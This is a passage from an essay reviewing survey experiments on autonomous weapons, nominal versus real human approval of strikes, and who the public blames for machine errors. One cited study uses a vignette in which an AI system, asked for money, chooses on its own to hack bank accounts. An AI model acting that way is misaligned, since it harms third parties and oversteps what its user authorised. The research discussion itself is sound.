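About half of the participants who refused to use autonomous weapons said their reason was that it offends human dignity for machines to kill and injure people, and about three in ten said it was that nobody can hold a machine responsible for an accidental shooting. Verdiesen and colleagues asked about dignity directly in an earlier Dutch experiment, which Arai and Matsumoto summarize. The scenario was a vehicle speeding towards a military supply convoy. Military personnel thought that a human-controlled drone showed more respect for human dignity than an autonomous weapon did, but among civilians the difference was not significant.

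Military officers are a special audience because they may one day have to use these systems. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In this type of survey, a computer builds each scenario from randomly chosen features. Every officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and level of autonomy, the number of civilian casualties, and whether any national or international rules governed the technology. Officers rated their trust in the technology after each scenario.

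Officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control than when it was fully autonomous. Greater precision also raised trust, from an average of 0.59 for technologies with moderate precision to 0.70 for those with maximum precision, on a scale from 0 to 1. International regulation raised trust as well. Lushenko showed the officers one scenario at both the beginning and the end, and their answers agreed 87 percent of the time, which suggests they answered with some care.

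Lushenko's scenarios state precision and casualties separately from the level of human control, which is an advantage over simpler scenarios. A reader told only that an officer supervises a drone may suppose that the drone makes fewer mistakes, and may approve of it for that reason. The officers who read Lushenko's scenarios had less need to guess at precision and casualties from the level of control, so their preference for some control is harder to explain as a preference for accuracy.

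But trust differs from acceptance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and in Brookings' *Trust but verify* he writes about service members' willingness to partner with AI on the battlefield. An officer can think a weapon is reliable but wrong to use, or unreliable but acceptable to use.

The most direct result on public support comes from an experiment by Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao (2023). According to Lushenko's summary, Americans supported AI more when it was more accurate and had less control, while the type of regulation made no difference. Accuracy also matters in other experiments. Rosendorf and colleagues found that a tendency to misidentify targets reduced American support for autonomous weapons more than the other risks they tested.

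*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that experiments in this field rely almost entirely on American participants and often describe the targets as "terrorists", which may push approval up. If people care less about how a terrorist dies, these scenarios could also understate how much a human's approval matters to them. A strike on a truck driver who may only be carrying pipes would be a harder case.

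The findings mostly point the same way. Japanese participants were somewhat more willing to use a weapon with a human operator, American officers trusted AI more under some human control, and the American public supported machines more when the machines had less control. None of these effects looks large, and in each case the human seems to have had an active role. The operator of a remote weapon chooses the target and decides when to fire, which is much more than approving a machine's choice. So even if such an operator makes machine killing more acceptable, someone who only clicks "approve" may not.

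### Putting a price on the human

Chan and Kurtis (2026) have planned an experiment, *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, that comes closer to testing approval itself. Their registered plan was to question about 1,500 American adults in the second half of May 2026. A computer would assign half of them to a story about autonomous weapons and half to one about AI judges. For each story, one group of about 375 people would read about an AI that acts with no human involved in real time, and another group of the same size would read about an AI with human oversight, meaning that a human "authorizes or can override each decision".

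Chan and Kurtis first ask participants to choose between human decision-making and the AI system, with no stated difference in results. They then ask whether participants would accept the AI if it protected civilians 1 percent better. If participants refuse, the improvement rises to 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and then up to 100 percent for those who still refuse. The improvement at which someone changes their choice is their switching point. Chan and Kurtis measure it separately for civilian protection, military success and cost, and also record who never switches.

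Switching points could show how much people value human oversight relative to other things. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the typical participant accepts a weapon under human oversight once it protects civilians 10 percent better than human decision-making does, but accepts a fully autonomous weapon only at 30 percent. Human oversight would then be worth 20 percentage points of civilian protection to that participant. If the two switching points were the same, participants would be placing no value on human oversight, even if they told pollsters otherwise.

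The researchers also plan to test whether people mean what they say. They have set aside $100 for Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, and each participant in the weapons groups can cancel the donation, halve it, leave it unchanged, raise it by half or double it. Leaving it unchanged earns a bonus of 75 cents, halving it or raising it by half earns 50 cents, and canceling or doubling it earns nothing. After the survey, the researchers will carry out the choice of one participant drawn at random. The sums are small, but giving up a bonus to double the donation takes more commitment than agreeing with a statement.

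The registry entry contains the plan but no results, and two features of the design will limit what the results can show about approval. The study defines oversight to include humans on the loop as well as humans in the loop, so the results may not show the effect of approval alone. The story may also leave participants to imagine how good the oversight is.

The second is the size of the groups. With 375 people in each and acceptance near 50 percent, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in initial acceptance. It could easily miss a gap of about 8 points, like the one in Japan. The switching points may reveal smaller differences because they contain more information than a yes or no answer.

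### The missing comparison

These researchers compared more human control with less, or oversight with none, so the difference they measured is the sum of the presence effect and the quality effect. None of them set out to compare hollow approval with real control, and no other experiment on lethal force seems to have done so. For example, Japanese participants preferred a human operator by 8 points, but we can't tell how many of those points a nominal overseer would have earned.

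An experiment that could tell would need three groups. In the truck case, all three could read that an army drone searches for rocket launchers, that its software has marked a truck as a launcher, and that the drone is four seconds from its last chance to attack. Participants would rate the acceptability of the system at that point, before anyone knows what is on the truck. The three versions would then differ as follows:

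- *No overseer.* The drone attacks without asking anyone.
- *Nominal overseer.* The drone attacks only if an officer approves. Her screen shows the words "rocket launcher" and a button, and she first hears of the truck when the four seconds begin. When the army secretly tested its officers with wrong targets, they refused these no more often than right ones.
- *Real overseer.* The drone attacks only if an officer approves. She has watched the truck on live video for ten minutes and can call off the attack. In the same secret tests, officers refused most of the wrong targets and few of the right ones.

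Every version mentions the four seconds because the army would otherwise seem recklessly hurried only in the nominal version. Participants might then rate that version lower for the hurry rather than for the empty approval.

A harder problem is that participants who prefer the careful officer may want fewer drivers killed rather than human control for its own sake. Researchers can separate the two motives by running a second version of the experiment, in which all three groups read that 2 percent of the attacks carried out hit the wrong target. The groups would need different drones to reach the same rate. A drone that attacks alone would have to be wrong 2 percent of the time, while one whose officer stops 60 percent of the wrong attacks and 5 percent of the right ones could be wrong about 4.6 percent of the time. If people still prefer the careful officer when the error rates are equal,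 they value her control for something other than the lives it saves. If the preference disappears, they had preferred her because she saved lives.

The researchers would also have to check whether participants believed the story. After the ratings, they could ask how likely the officer would have been to stop the attack if the truck had been carrying pipes. People in the nominal group should answer that she would have been no more likely to stop it than to stop an attack on a real launcher. Some won't, just as more than a third of the Japanese participants did not accept the casualty figures they were given. The researchers should still keep these people in the main comparison, because dropping them would undo the random assignment. But if there are many of them, the story has failed to convey that the officer's approval is nominal, and the measured presence effect will partly reflect control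 that participants imagined she had.

A fourth group would make the old polls easier to interpret. Its members would read only that an officer must approve each attack, with nothing about her screen, her time or her record. ARI's respondents had roughly the same information. If this group's ratings matched the real-overseer group's and the nominal group's were much lower, people who ask for approval would be picturing a careful officer, and an army that provided only nominal approval would not be giving them what they asked for. If this group's ratings instead matched the nominal group's, and both were well above those for the drone that attacks alone, approval would be enough for most people even when they know how little it involves.

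Such a study would need about 1,700 people in four groups, a couple of hundred more than Chan and Kurtis planned to question. Detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups with 80 percent probability takes about 400 people in each. To claim that the quality of oversight makes no real difference, a researcher would need to show that any effect is smaller than that in either direction, which takes about 430 people in each group. The second form, with equal error rates, would need another 1,700 people.

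## Whether the supervising human takes the blame

If a rushed officer approves a drone strike on a truck thought to be carrying a launcher, her approval may make the drone more acceptable to the public before it attacks. If the launcher turns out to be irrigation pipes and the driver has been killed, people can also blame her.

Elish took her term for this, the moral crumple zone, from car design. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company or army behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they rarely did so. Public accounts focused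 on the pilots' mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines humans working with drone swarms in emergencies, applies the term especially to cases where the human in the loop is only a rubber stamp.

The same death can involve both a responsibility gap, where there is nobody the public could justly blame, and a crumple zone, where the public blames somebody unjustly. If nobody who built, bought or commanded the drone understood it well enough to be responsible for the driver's death, the officer, who understood it least, may still take the blame.

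Experiments on onlookers can test whether a supervising human draws blame at all, and whether she still draws it when she had no real control. (Supervisors' own sense of responsibility, which Faas and colleagues measured, is a separate matter.)

### Blame for being there

*In the loop, out of sync* is listed as a poster by Ritsaart Reimann and Markus Kneer in the conference program of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026). It describes a hospital that uses an AI system called Astra to sort incoming patients by urgency. Astra wrongly classifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions of this story, with a nurse in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. They rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned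 it.

Readers held the nurse about equally responsible whether she was in the loop or on the loop. Both ratings were more than 1.39 standard deviations higher than her rating out of the loop, which is a very large effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about an 84 percent chance that a random reader of a version with a supervising nurse would hold her more responsible than a random reader of the version without one.

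These participants assigned blame in much the same way whether the human had to approve each decision or could only stop it, a distinction that scholars and regulators emphasize. The first experiment had only about 87 people per version, so it could have missed a fairly small difference, but a second experiment with 520 people showed the same general pattern. In the truck case, this would mean that an officer who fails to press "stop" gets about as much blame as one who presses "approve".

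A supervising nurse has a role the other nurse doesn't, so it isn't surprising that people hold her more responsible. It matters more whether her presence reduces the blame on anyone else. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, give the best numbers on this. They described cars with two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and can override. Either could be a human or a machine. In the relevant stories, the first driver stays on course towards a pedestrian, the second fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings. When a driver was a machine, participants rated either the car or the company behind it.

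| Study | Arrangement | Average rating of the machine that drives |
|---|---|---|
| First (786 people) | A second machine monitors | 68.0 |
| First | A human monitors | 57.2 |
| Second (779 people) | Nobody monitors | 75.6 |
| Second | A human monitors | 59.5 |

The machine makes the same mistake in every row. Adding a human monitor lowered the machine's blame rating by 11 points in the first study and 16 in the second. The monitor in the second study received about 68 points, according to the regression estimates. At most 16 of those, roughly a quarter, can have been transferred from the machine. So a supervisor does seem to relieve the machine and its maker of some blame, but most of the blame she receives is additional.

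The difference in blame between human and machine is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. When both had erred, people in the first two studies rated the human about 17 points above the machine on a 100-point blame scale. The gap was 11 points when the crash was presented as a realistic newspaper article. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read such articles, it was less than 3 points, so they blamed the two about equally. The studies with newspaper articles didn't include a car without a human driver, so they can't show whether Americans in general blame the machine less when there is one.

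The triage experiment complicates this further, because Astra's own rating was effectively the same in all three versions. Apart from the nurse's, only the ratings of the IT staff and the board differed, by more than 0.73 standard deviations. The written results give the size of that difference but not its direction. Blame for the people behind the system probably fell when a nurse supervised it, as blame for the automated car did, but if it rose, the nurse's supervision reduced nobody's blame. The two experiments may also agree more than they seem to. Awad and colleagues pooled ratings of the car with ratings of its maker, so a drop in blame for the maker would appear in their results as a drop in blame for the car.

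### An override that nobody could use

None of this tests the harsher half of Elish's idea, since the human in the car could have swerved. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) comes much closer. It reports that people blamed the human more for an AI's mistake when the system had a manual mode, an option to hand control back to the human, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. This is a presence effect in the strict sense, because blame rose even though the manual mode added only nominal control.

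In the same experiments, people wanted a manual mode even when the AI was more efficient without it and the option cost extra. The control that people insist on giving a human may therefore lead them to blame that person later.

Arnestad and colleagues examined two explanations. The first is that a human with an override looks more like a cause of the accident, and the second is that it is easier to imagine how things might have gone if she had used it. Both explanations fit the officer even better than they fit a driver with a useless override. Her click set off the strike, and if she had refused, the truck driver would be alive. But she had no reason to refuse, because her screen displayed "rocket launcher". People who ask only whether she could have stopped the strike will answer yes, and may never ask whether she could have known that she should.

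Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, asked about ability directly. Their 250 participants read about Robyn, whose partly automated car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then meets a situation it can't handle and signals Robyn to take over at once. Robyn fails, and the car crashes. In one version Robyn has been watching the road. In the others Robyn has been distracted for a shorter or longer time, either by choice (looking for a podcast, reading the news) or because Robyn's mind wandered (thinking about dinner, daydreaming about a holiday).

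Before assigning responsibility, participants rated how aware Robyn was and how able to take control. They rated Robyn as less aware of the road when distracted, and as less able to avoid the crash when less aware. Yet their ratings of Robyn's ability were almost unrelated to how much they blamed Robyn. For every 10 points by which they rated Robyn more able, they assigned about 0.7 points more responsibility (99 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 2.3). They assigned Robyn an estimated 65 points more responsibility than the car and about 56 more than its manufacturer.

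This result is weak evidence that real control doesn't matter to people, because distraction is a fault as well as a loss of control. People don't excuse a drunk driver for being unable to brake in time. Participants blamed the distracted Robyn somewhat more than the attentive one, and many explained that a driver who uses such a car has agreed to supervise it. Anger at the inattention could have cancelled out any sympathy for the lost control. The daydreaming versions were meant to address this problem, but participants blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for listening to a podcast.

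The attentive Robyn is the better comparison for the officer, and the gap in blame between driver and manufacturer is far too wide for distraction to explain. Even a driver who was doing the job properly seems to have taken most of the blame when the car called on her too late. Only a few participants mentioned that people react slowly or lose concentration, and those who did held Robyn less responsible. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how badly people supervise automation, and they leave open whether doing so would change the ratings.

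They also cite earlier studies of fully autonomous cars with no wheel, pedals or override, in which the public held the car or its maker responsible. Together with the manual-mode result, this suggests that people pay much more attention to whether a human had a way to intervene than to whether it would have helped. If so, giving the officer a single button would be enough for the public to blame them.

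Reimann and Kneer's second triage experiment tested the quality of control differently, by crossing the nurse's three positions with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful control. In half of the stories, Astra responded to the reasons that matter and somebody understood what it could do. In the other half, these conditions failed. The failure made no detectable difference to how responsible people held the nurse for supervising the system (p > .735), and with 520 participants the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of much more than 0.2 standard deviations.

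Participants blamed the IT staff and the board more when the conditions failed. On the usual conversion, the effects are about 0.3 standard deviations for the staff and 0.4 for the board, which is small to medium. Participants did not blame the nurse or Astra any less, so the design failures added blame "higher up the decision-making chain", although the abstract describes this as a shift.

The result might have been different if the two conditions had focused on the nurse rather than the whole system. A reader could easily suppose that a nurse with a badly designed program can still see the patient in front of her, and nothing suggests that the stories ruled this out. The experiment shows that bad design doesn't excuse the human operator, which is close to showing that nominal control doesn't excuse her, but isn't the same. Reimann and Kneer have run more scenarios, with 3,700 participants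 in total, and some of those may separate bad design from nominal control, but the hospital scenario is the one they describe in detail.

### When people let the human off

Other experiments suggest that blame depends on more than who was nearest to the harm. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) compared harm by human soldiers with identical harm by autonomous robot soldiers, and made the same comparison for cars. People blamed a soldier who did the harm himself more than one who had handed his duties to a robot. The less involved the human was, the less people blamed him and the more they blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. They also blamed him less if he was unaware of the programming that led to the harm.

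McManus and colleagues found the same pattern whether participants rated each party's blame separately or divided a total amount of blame between the parties, which is good evidence that blame moved from the human to the company.

Their result fits Zwald and colleagues' finding that Americans blamed drone operators less as the machine did more by itself. Kneer and Stuart report that more blame shifts from the human user to an AI system when the system is more sophisticated, and Kneer and Christen found that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems.

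Blame also seems to depend on who chose the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user asks an AI system for money and the AI gets it by hacking bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack, blame averaged 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the averages were 50 and 74. Giving the AI its own goal as well made almost no further difference.

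The officer falls between these cases. The drone picked the truck, as the AI picked the bank accounts, but she was shown its choice and approved it. The experiment didn't include a user who approved the hacking after four seconds' thought, which would have tested her case.

The sharpest challenge comes from *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025). In three experiments with 628 people, a human and a machine each contributed independently to a harm, in settings that included driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third experiment, more blame for either one meant less for the other. On this evidence, people hold machines to the same standard as humans.

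Some of the research on cars supports this. In some of the scenarios used by Awad and colleagues, only the second driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the first driver would not have hit. People blamed the driver at fault about 60 points more than the other, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. The human was blamed more than the machine only when both had made a mistake.

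Supervision may explain some of the disagreement. The experiments by Meier and colleagues involved no supervision. A supervisor has a duty to catch the machine's mistakes, so when she misses one, she has failed in a duty that an independent colleague doesn't have. Observers could then blame her more than the machine without being prejudiced against humans. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the scenarios used by Awad and colleagues, the human also got more blame when the human drove and the machine was supposed to step in.

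If blame follows norms, whether people blame the officer depends on what they think her duty is. If it is to approve whatever the procedure tells her to approve, she has done it, and the general who wrote the procedure deserves much of the blame. If it is to look carefully before anyone dies, she has failed to do it, although the army made it impossible. The word "approve" makes people more likely to think she has the second duty, especially if the army advertises its human in the loop as a safeguard.

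### How much of the crumple zone is real

Elish is right that giving a human a supervisory role draws blame to her, at least in hospitals and cars. The evidence that people blame her more than her control would justify is good but narrower. It comes mainly from the manual-mode experiments, with support from the case of the attentive Robyn. This tendency has limits, since when soldiers didn't know about the programming, people made allowance for what the soldiers could have known.

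The claim that the supervising human protects the people behind the machine from blame has weaker support. Adding a human monitor reduced the automated car's blame by 11 to 16 points, or roughly a fifth, which still left it near 60. The hospital's board got more blame when the system was badly designed, whatever the nurse's role.

But Elish was writing about investigators, companies, courts and newspapers, and a survey can't reproduce them. Participants in an experiment learn all the relevant facts at once and have nothing at stake, while a manufacturer after a real crash has lawyers and a reason to draw attention to the driver. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact, but the software didn't recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the emergency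 braking. Prosecutors cleared the company of criminal liability and, as Awad and colleagues note, press coverage concentrated on the distracted safety driver. The driver was later charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

This case is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, though it is often presented as a perfect one. The treatment of the company fits, but the driver fits less well because she had some real control and failed to use it. She had been looking at her phone, and someone watching the road might well have braked in time. The officer with four seconds and two words on a screen would fit the term better.

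### From the hospital to the battlefield

Awad and colleagues suspect that their pattern extends to military personnel, with some complications. Of the civilian cases, the triage nurse is probably the closest to an officer who uses a decision-support system. Both receive a machine's classification of a person they may know nothing else about, both have other cases waiting, and a mistake by either can kill someone. A driver with an automated car resembles a supervisor on the loop, who may have nothing to do for hours and then have only a moment to intervene.

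The officer's lack of choice should help her. Beckers' participants held it against Robyn that using such a car is voluntary and comes with a commitment to supervise it. Drivers buy their cars and enjoy using them, but an officer serves where her superiors post her, with the software and the four seconds they give her. People may well excuse someone who follows orders inside a system she didn't choose. Unlike a private driver, she also has a commander. The closest parallel to a commander is the hospital board, whose blame rose most when the system was badly designed. A general who bought a drone that confuses pipes with rockets could expect a similar rise in blame.

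Killing is also the purpose of a strike, so refusing to strike can be a mistake. People rarely blame a driver for braking, but an officer who refuses to attack a real launcher may have to answer for the people it kills in the town. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarizes an experiment in which a drone pilot must either launch a strike that endangers a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for canceling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. The pilot was deciding alone rather than approving a machine's proposal. If the result also holds for approval, an officer who is worried about blame has a reason to say yes, and the public would be pushing her to approve strikes even though it wants her there to restrain them.

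Every participant in the triage experiment knew that there was a nurse, but after a real strike an army may say only that a human approved it, without naming anyone. It is hard to stay angry at an unnamed captain. People could then blame the army as a whole, the government or the company that made the software, and their choice may depend a good deal on which of these a news story mentions. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause of the harm.

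The identity of the dead might matter too. Readers in the attacking country may be more inclined to forgive everyone involved, including the officer, when the victim is a truck driver in an enemy country than when the victim is a patient or pedestrian who could be their neighbor. The driver's relatives would read the story differently, but none of these experiments was designed to survey people on the side being attacked.

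The studies with military scenarios don't settle any of this, because the humans in them either act for themselves, hand the job over completely or operate a drone with more or less automation. None of them is known to lack real control over a strike that they formally approve. The three versions of the truck story that would measure acceptance could also measure blame, with one more page at the end. After rating the weapon, participants would learn that the truck was carrying pipes and that its driver is dead. They would then rate, on separate scales, how much blame the officer, the commander who set up the procedure and the drone's manufacturer each deserve.

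In the real-oversight version the officer had ten minutes of video and still got it wrong, so people who care about control should blame her much more than the officer who had four seconds. If they blame the two about equally, then having the button is enough to draw blame, regardless of how much control the officer had. The commander's rating would test the rest of Elish's idea. He is responsible for the drone in every version, and in the nominal one he has also put an officer in front of a screen with no useful information. If people blame him less for that than for sending the drone out alone, then the officer's presence has protected him, and he would have good reason to keep her there even if she never stops a strike.

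## Why a human's approval might matter to people

A commander can keep an officer in front of that screen only as long as the public accepts her approval, and whether people accept it depends on why they want her there. Some may expect her to catch the drone's mistakes, while others may want somebody to answer for the driver's death. Some may believe that only a human should be allowed to decide to kill him. Others may think a strike is legitimate once someone with the proper authority has permitted it. People with these different reasons would react differently on learning that she had four seconds and the words "rocket launcher" to go on.

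### A human to catch mistakes

If people value the officer because they expect her to catch mistakes, they should stop valuing her once they learn that she catches hardly any. The hasty reviewer described earlier reduces the share of wrong attacks from 10 percent to only 9.6 percent. Anyone who cares about accuracy alone should find a drone she oversees about as acceptable as one that attacks without human approval.

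In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested how much accuracy matters. They asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force's commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can send a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot decides what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose program decides. Participants said which he should use. Some read nothing about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, some read that it was the same for both drones, and others read that it was higher for the piloted one.

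| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 (not significant) | about 66% |

The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't. If 7 percent give an answer, its odds are 7 to 93, and an odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds. Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 percent and the odds ratios. The other shares are approximate and calculated from those figures.

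The largest change comes between the second and third rows. About half the participants would apparently choose the pilot when the risks are equal, but the machine when it is modestly safer for civilians. They value having a human decide, but less than a modest gain in accuracy.

But people must want something besides accuracy. When the risks were equal, about 87 percent chose the piloted drone, though someone who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either. About a third still chose it after reading that it was much more likely to hit civilians, though some of them may not have believed the figures.

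Americans tend to assume that the human is more accurate when they aren't given figures. In a separate survey, 300 people read the story with the risks left out and estimated them. On average they put the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Most participants who chose the pilot without seeing any figures mentioned concerns about error. One participant wrote that with a pilot "at least there's a human making the ultimate decision in identifying targets".

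These estimates seem to conflict with the experiments by Zwald and colleagues, in which a system's level of autonomy made little difference to how reliable Americans thought it was. The difference in method may explain why. The 300 people estimated both risks, which invites a comparison, while someone who reads about a single system may never ask whether a human would do better.

Accuracy also affects support outside the United States. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a similar experiment with Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, published as *Mind over Metal* (2026). According to the summary in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about targeting risks changed support in similar ways in all four countries, though Chinese participants were more supportive overall. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist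 group or an aggressive state, which eases the worry that earlier results depended on using terrorists as targets.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, though, the human replaces the program rather than checking its choices. Someone who believes a drone picks targets better than a pilot does may still want an officer to check the drone's choices, provided the officer can catch its mistakes. The experiment therefore can't show how far acceptance would fall if people learned that the person approving the targets had no real chance of catching mistakes.

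### Somebody to answer for the death

An officer who approves a machine's decisions to kill gives people someone to blame, even if she catches none of its mistakes. If people value her approval for that reason, it should make the killing more acceptable to them even when they know the approval is a formality, unless they also care whether the blame is fair.

Philosophers have worried for two decades that nobody will be answerable for what machines do. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) traces the argument to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. It rests on the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can control. If a wheel comes off a car, the driver is blameless as long as she drove responsibly, had the car checked and could not have foreseen the failure. Matthias argued that a machine that learns can change in ways its makers and users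 cannot predict, so they may be just as blameless when it does harm. Blaming the machine makes little sense either, which leaves a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can properly be blamed.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. Sparrow argued that because the designers built it to make its own choices, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander who sent it could not control what it chose, and nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer.

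Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that armies must not use autonomous weapons, because no one can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Critics reply that people can be held responsible for their earlier decisions. They argue that a programmer or commander who fails to take the steps needed to prevent harm is already at fault, and that armies have always shared responsibility along a chain of command.

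Sparrow also asked whether human approval would solve the problem. The manager of a US Army robotics program had assured him that a human would approve any decision to fire. Sparrow accepted that this would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expected the human to be removed from the decision as battles became faster. By his own reasoning, though, nominal approval would not help even while it lasted, because the public would be blaming someone who did not deserve it. If it is unjust to blame a commander for a choice he could not control, it is also unjust to blame an officer who had four seconds and two words.

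Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, adds a claim about what people want. His argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look to blame and punish that agent, or somebody they consider responsible for it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more of these harms.
3. People will therefore want to blame the robots, or those who make and program them.
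4. Neither the robots nor their makers and programmers will deserve this blame.
5. If people want to blame someone and nobody deserves it, there is a *retribution gap*.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher cites evidence that every human society punishes, that people in experiments punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to the offender's guilt rather than to its value as a deterrent. The fourth step is easier to dispute. Danaher holds that people deserve retributive blame if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so a general who knew that his drone confused pipes with rockets would deserve it. But where the fourth step does hold, the gap is hard to close, because retribution requires a guilty person, unlike compensation, which an insurance fund can pay to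 the driver's family without proving anyone's guilt.

Danaher wrote about everyday robots rather than weapons, but Kneer and Christen tested the idea on a version of Sparrow's case with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI system that makes its own decisions in the other. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

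Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI, by 0.58, 0.70 and 0.73 respectively. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the average responsibility of pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the versions. The AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, although Sparrow had expected people to balk at blaming a machine.

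Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system. But in their data, people held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human. They held him less responsible only in comparison with a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.

Nobody in the story approves the attack on the soldiers, yet participants readily held someone responsible. The public may therefore not need a human to have approved an attack in order to blame someone for it. The finding of equal team responsibility is uncertain, because an experiment of this size would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations more often than not. It is also easy to blame a general who is named in the story and asked about in the questionnaire.

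Kneer and Christen did not ask whether people would accept the weapon, but Rosendorf and colleagues asked people to choose between weapons. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group chose the autonomous drone about as often as the group that read only that the risks were equal. The comparison involved 391 people, so a rise in support of less than about 10 percentage points could have gone undetected. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, most people thought it would be harder to assign legal accountability (57 percent) or moral responsibility (55 percent) for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but neither belief significantly predicted which drone they preferred.

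An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), points the same way. Americans approved less of a strike that killed civilians as the weapon became more autonomous, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. If people disapproved because they could find nobody to blame, blame should have fallen along with approval. (Zwald and colleagues did find that blame for the operator fell, so the evidence on blame is mixed.)

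Some people clearly care about accountability, including some of the Japanese participants who refused to use autonomous weapons. But there is little sign that naming a responsible human makes many people more willing to accept the machine. The approving officer may be taking blame the public would have been content to put on her commander.

### Only a human may decide to kill

Some people may want a human to decide even if she is no more accurate than the machine and someone else could be blamed. One participant in *Algorithmic Aversion?* wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". How such people would judge hollow approval depends on what they count as deciding. Pressing the button may be enough for them, but if they think deciding requires weighing whether this particular person should die, then the officer only passed on the drone's decision.

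The usual argument from human dignity favors the stricter reading. Its defenders say that a machine does not understand what taking a life means, while a soldier can deliberate and hold fire. The officer knows what death is, but she has seen nothing of the driver that could make her hesitate. By this argument, killing him with her approval is not much different from letting the drone attack alone.

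It is hard to tell how many people hold such a principle, because people can have strong moral objections to these weapons for reasons other than the absence of a human. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish whether a view is a moral conviction from whether it concerns what the weapon is or what it does. One person may be morally convinced that a machine must never kill, while another is just as convinced that an army must use whatever kills the fewest civilians. The second person might oppose autonomous drones today but would demand them once they killed fewer civilians than the alternatives. People can also hold either view without much conviction, which gives four kinds of reasoning in all. In two surveys of Americans, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had different kinds of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes,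 especially the protection of civilians.

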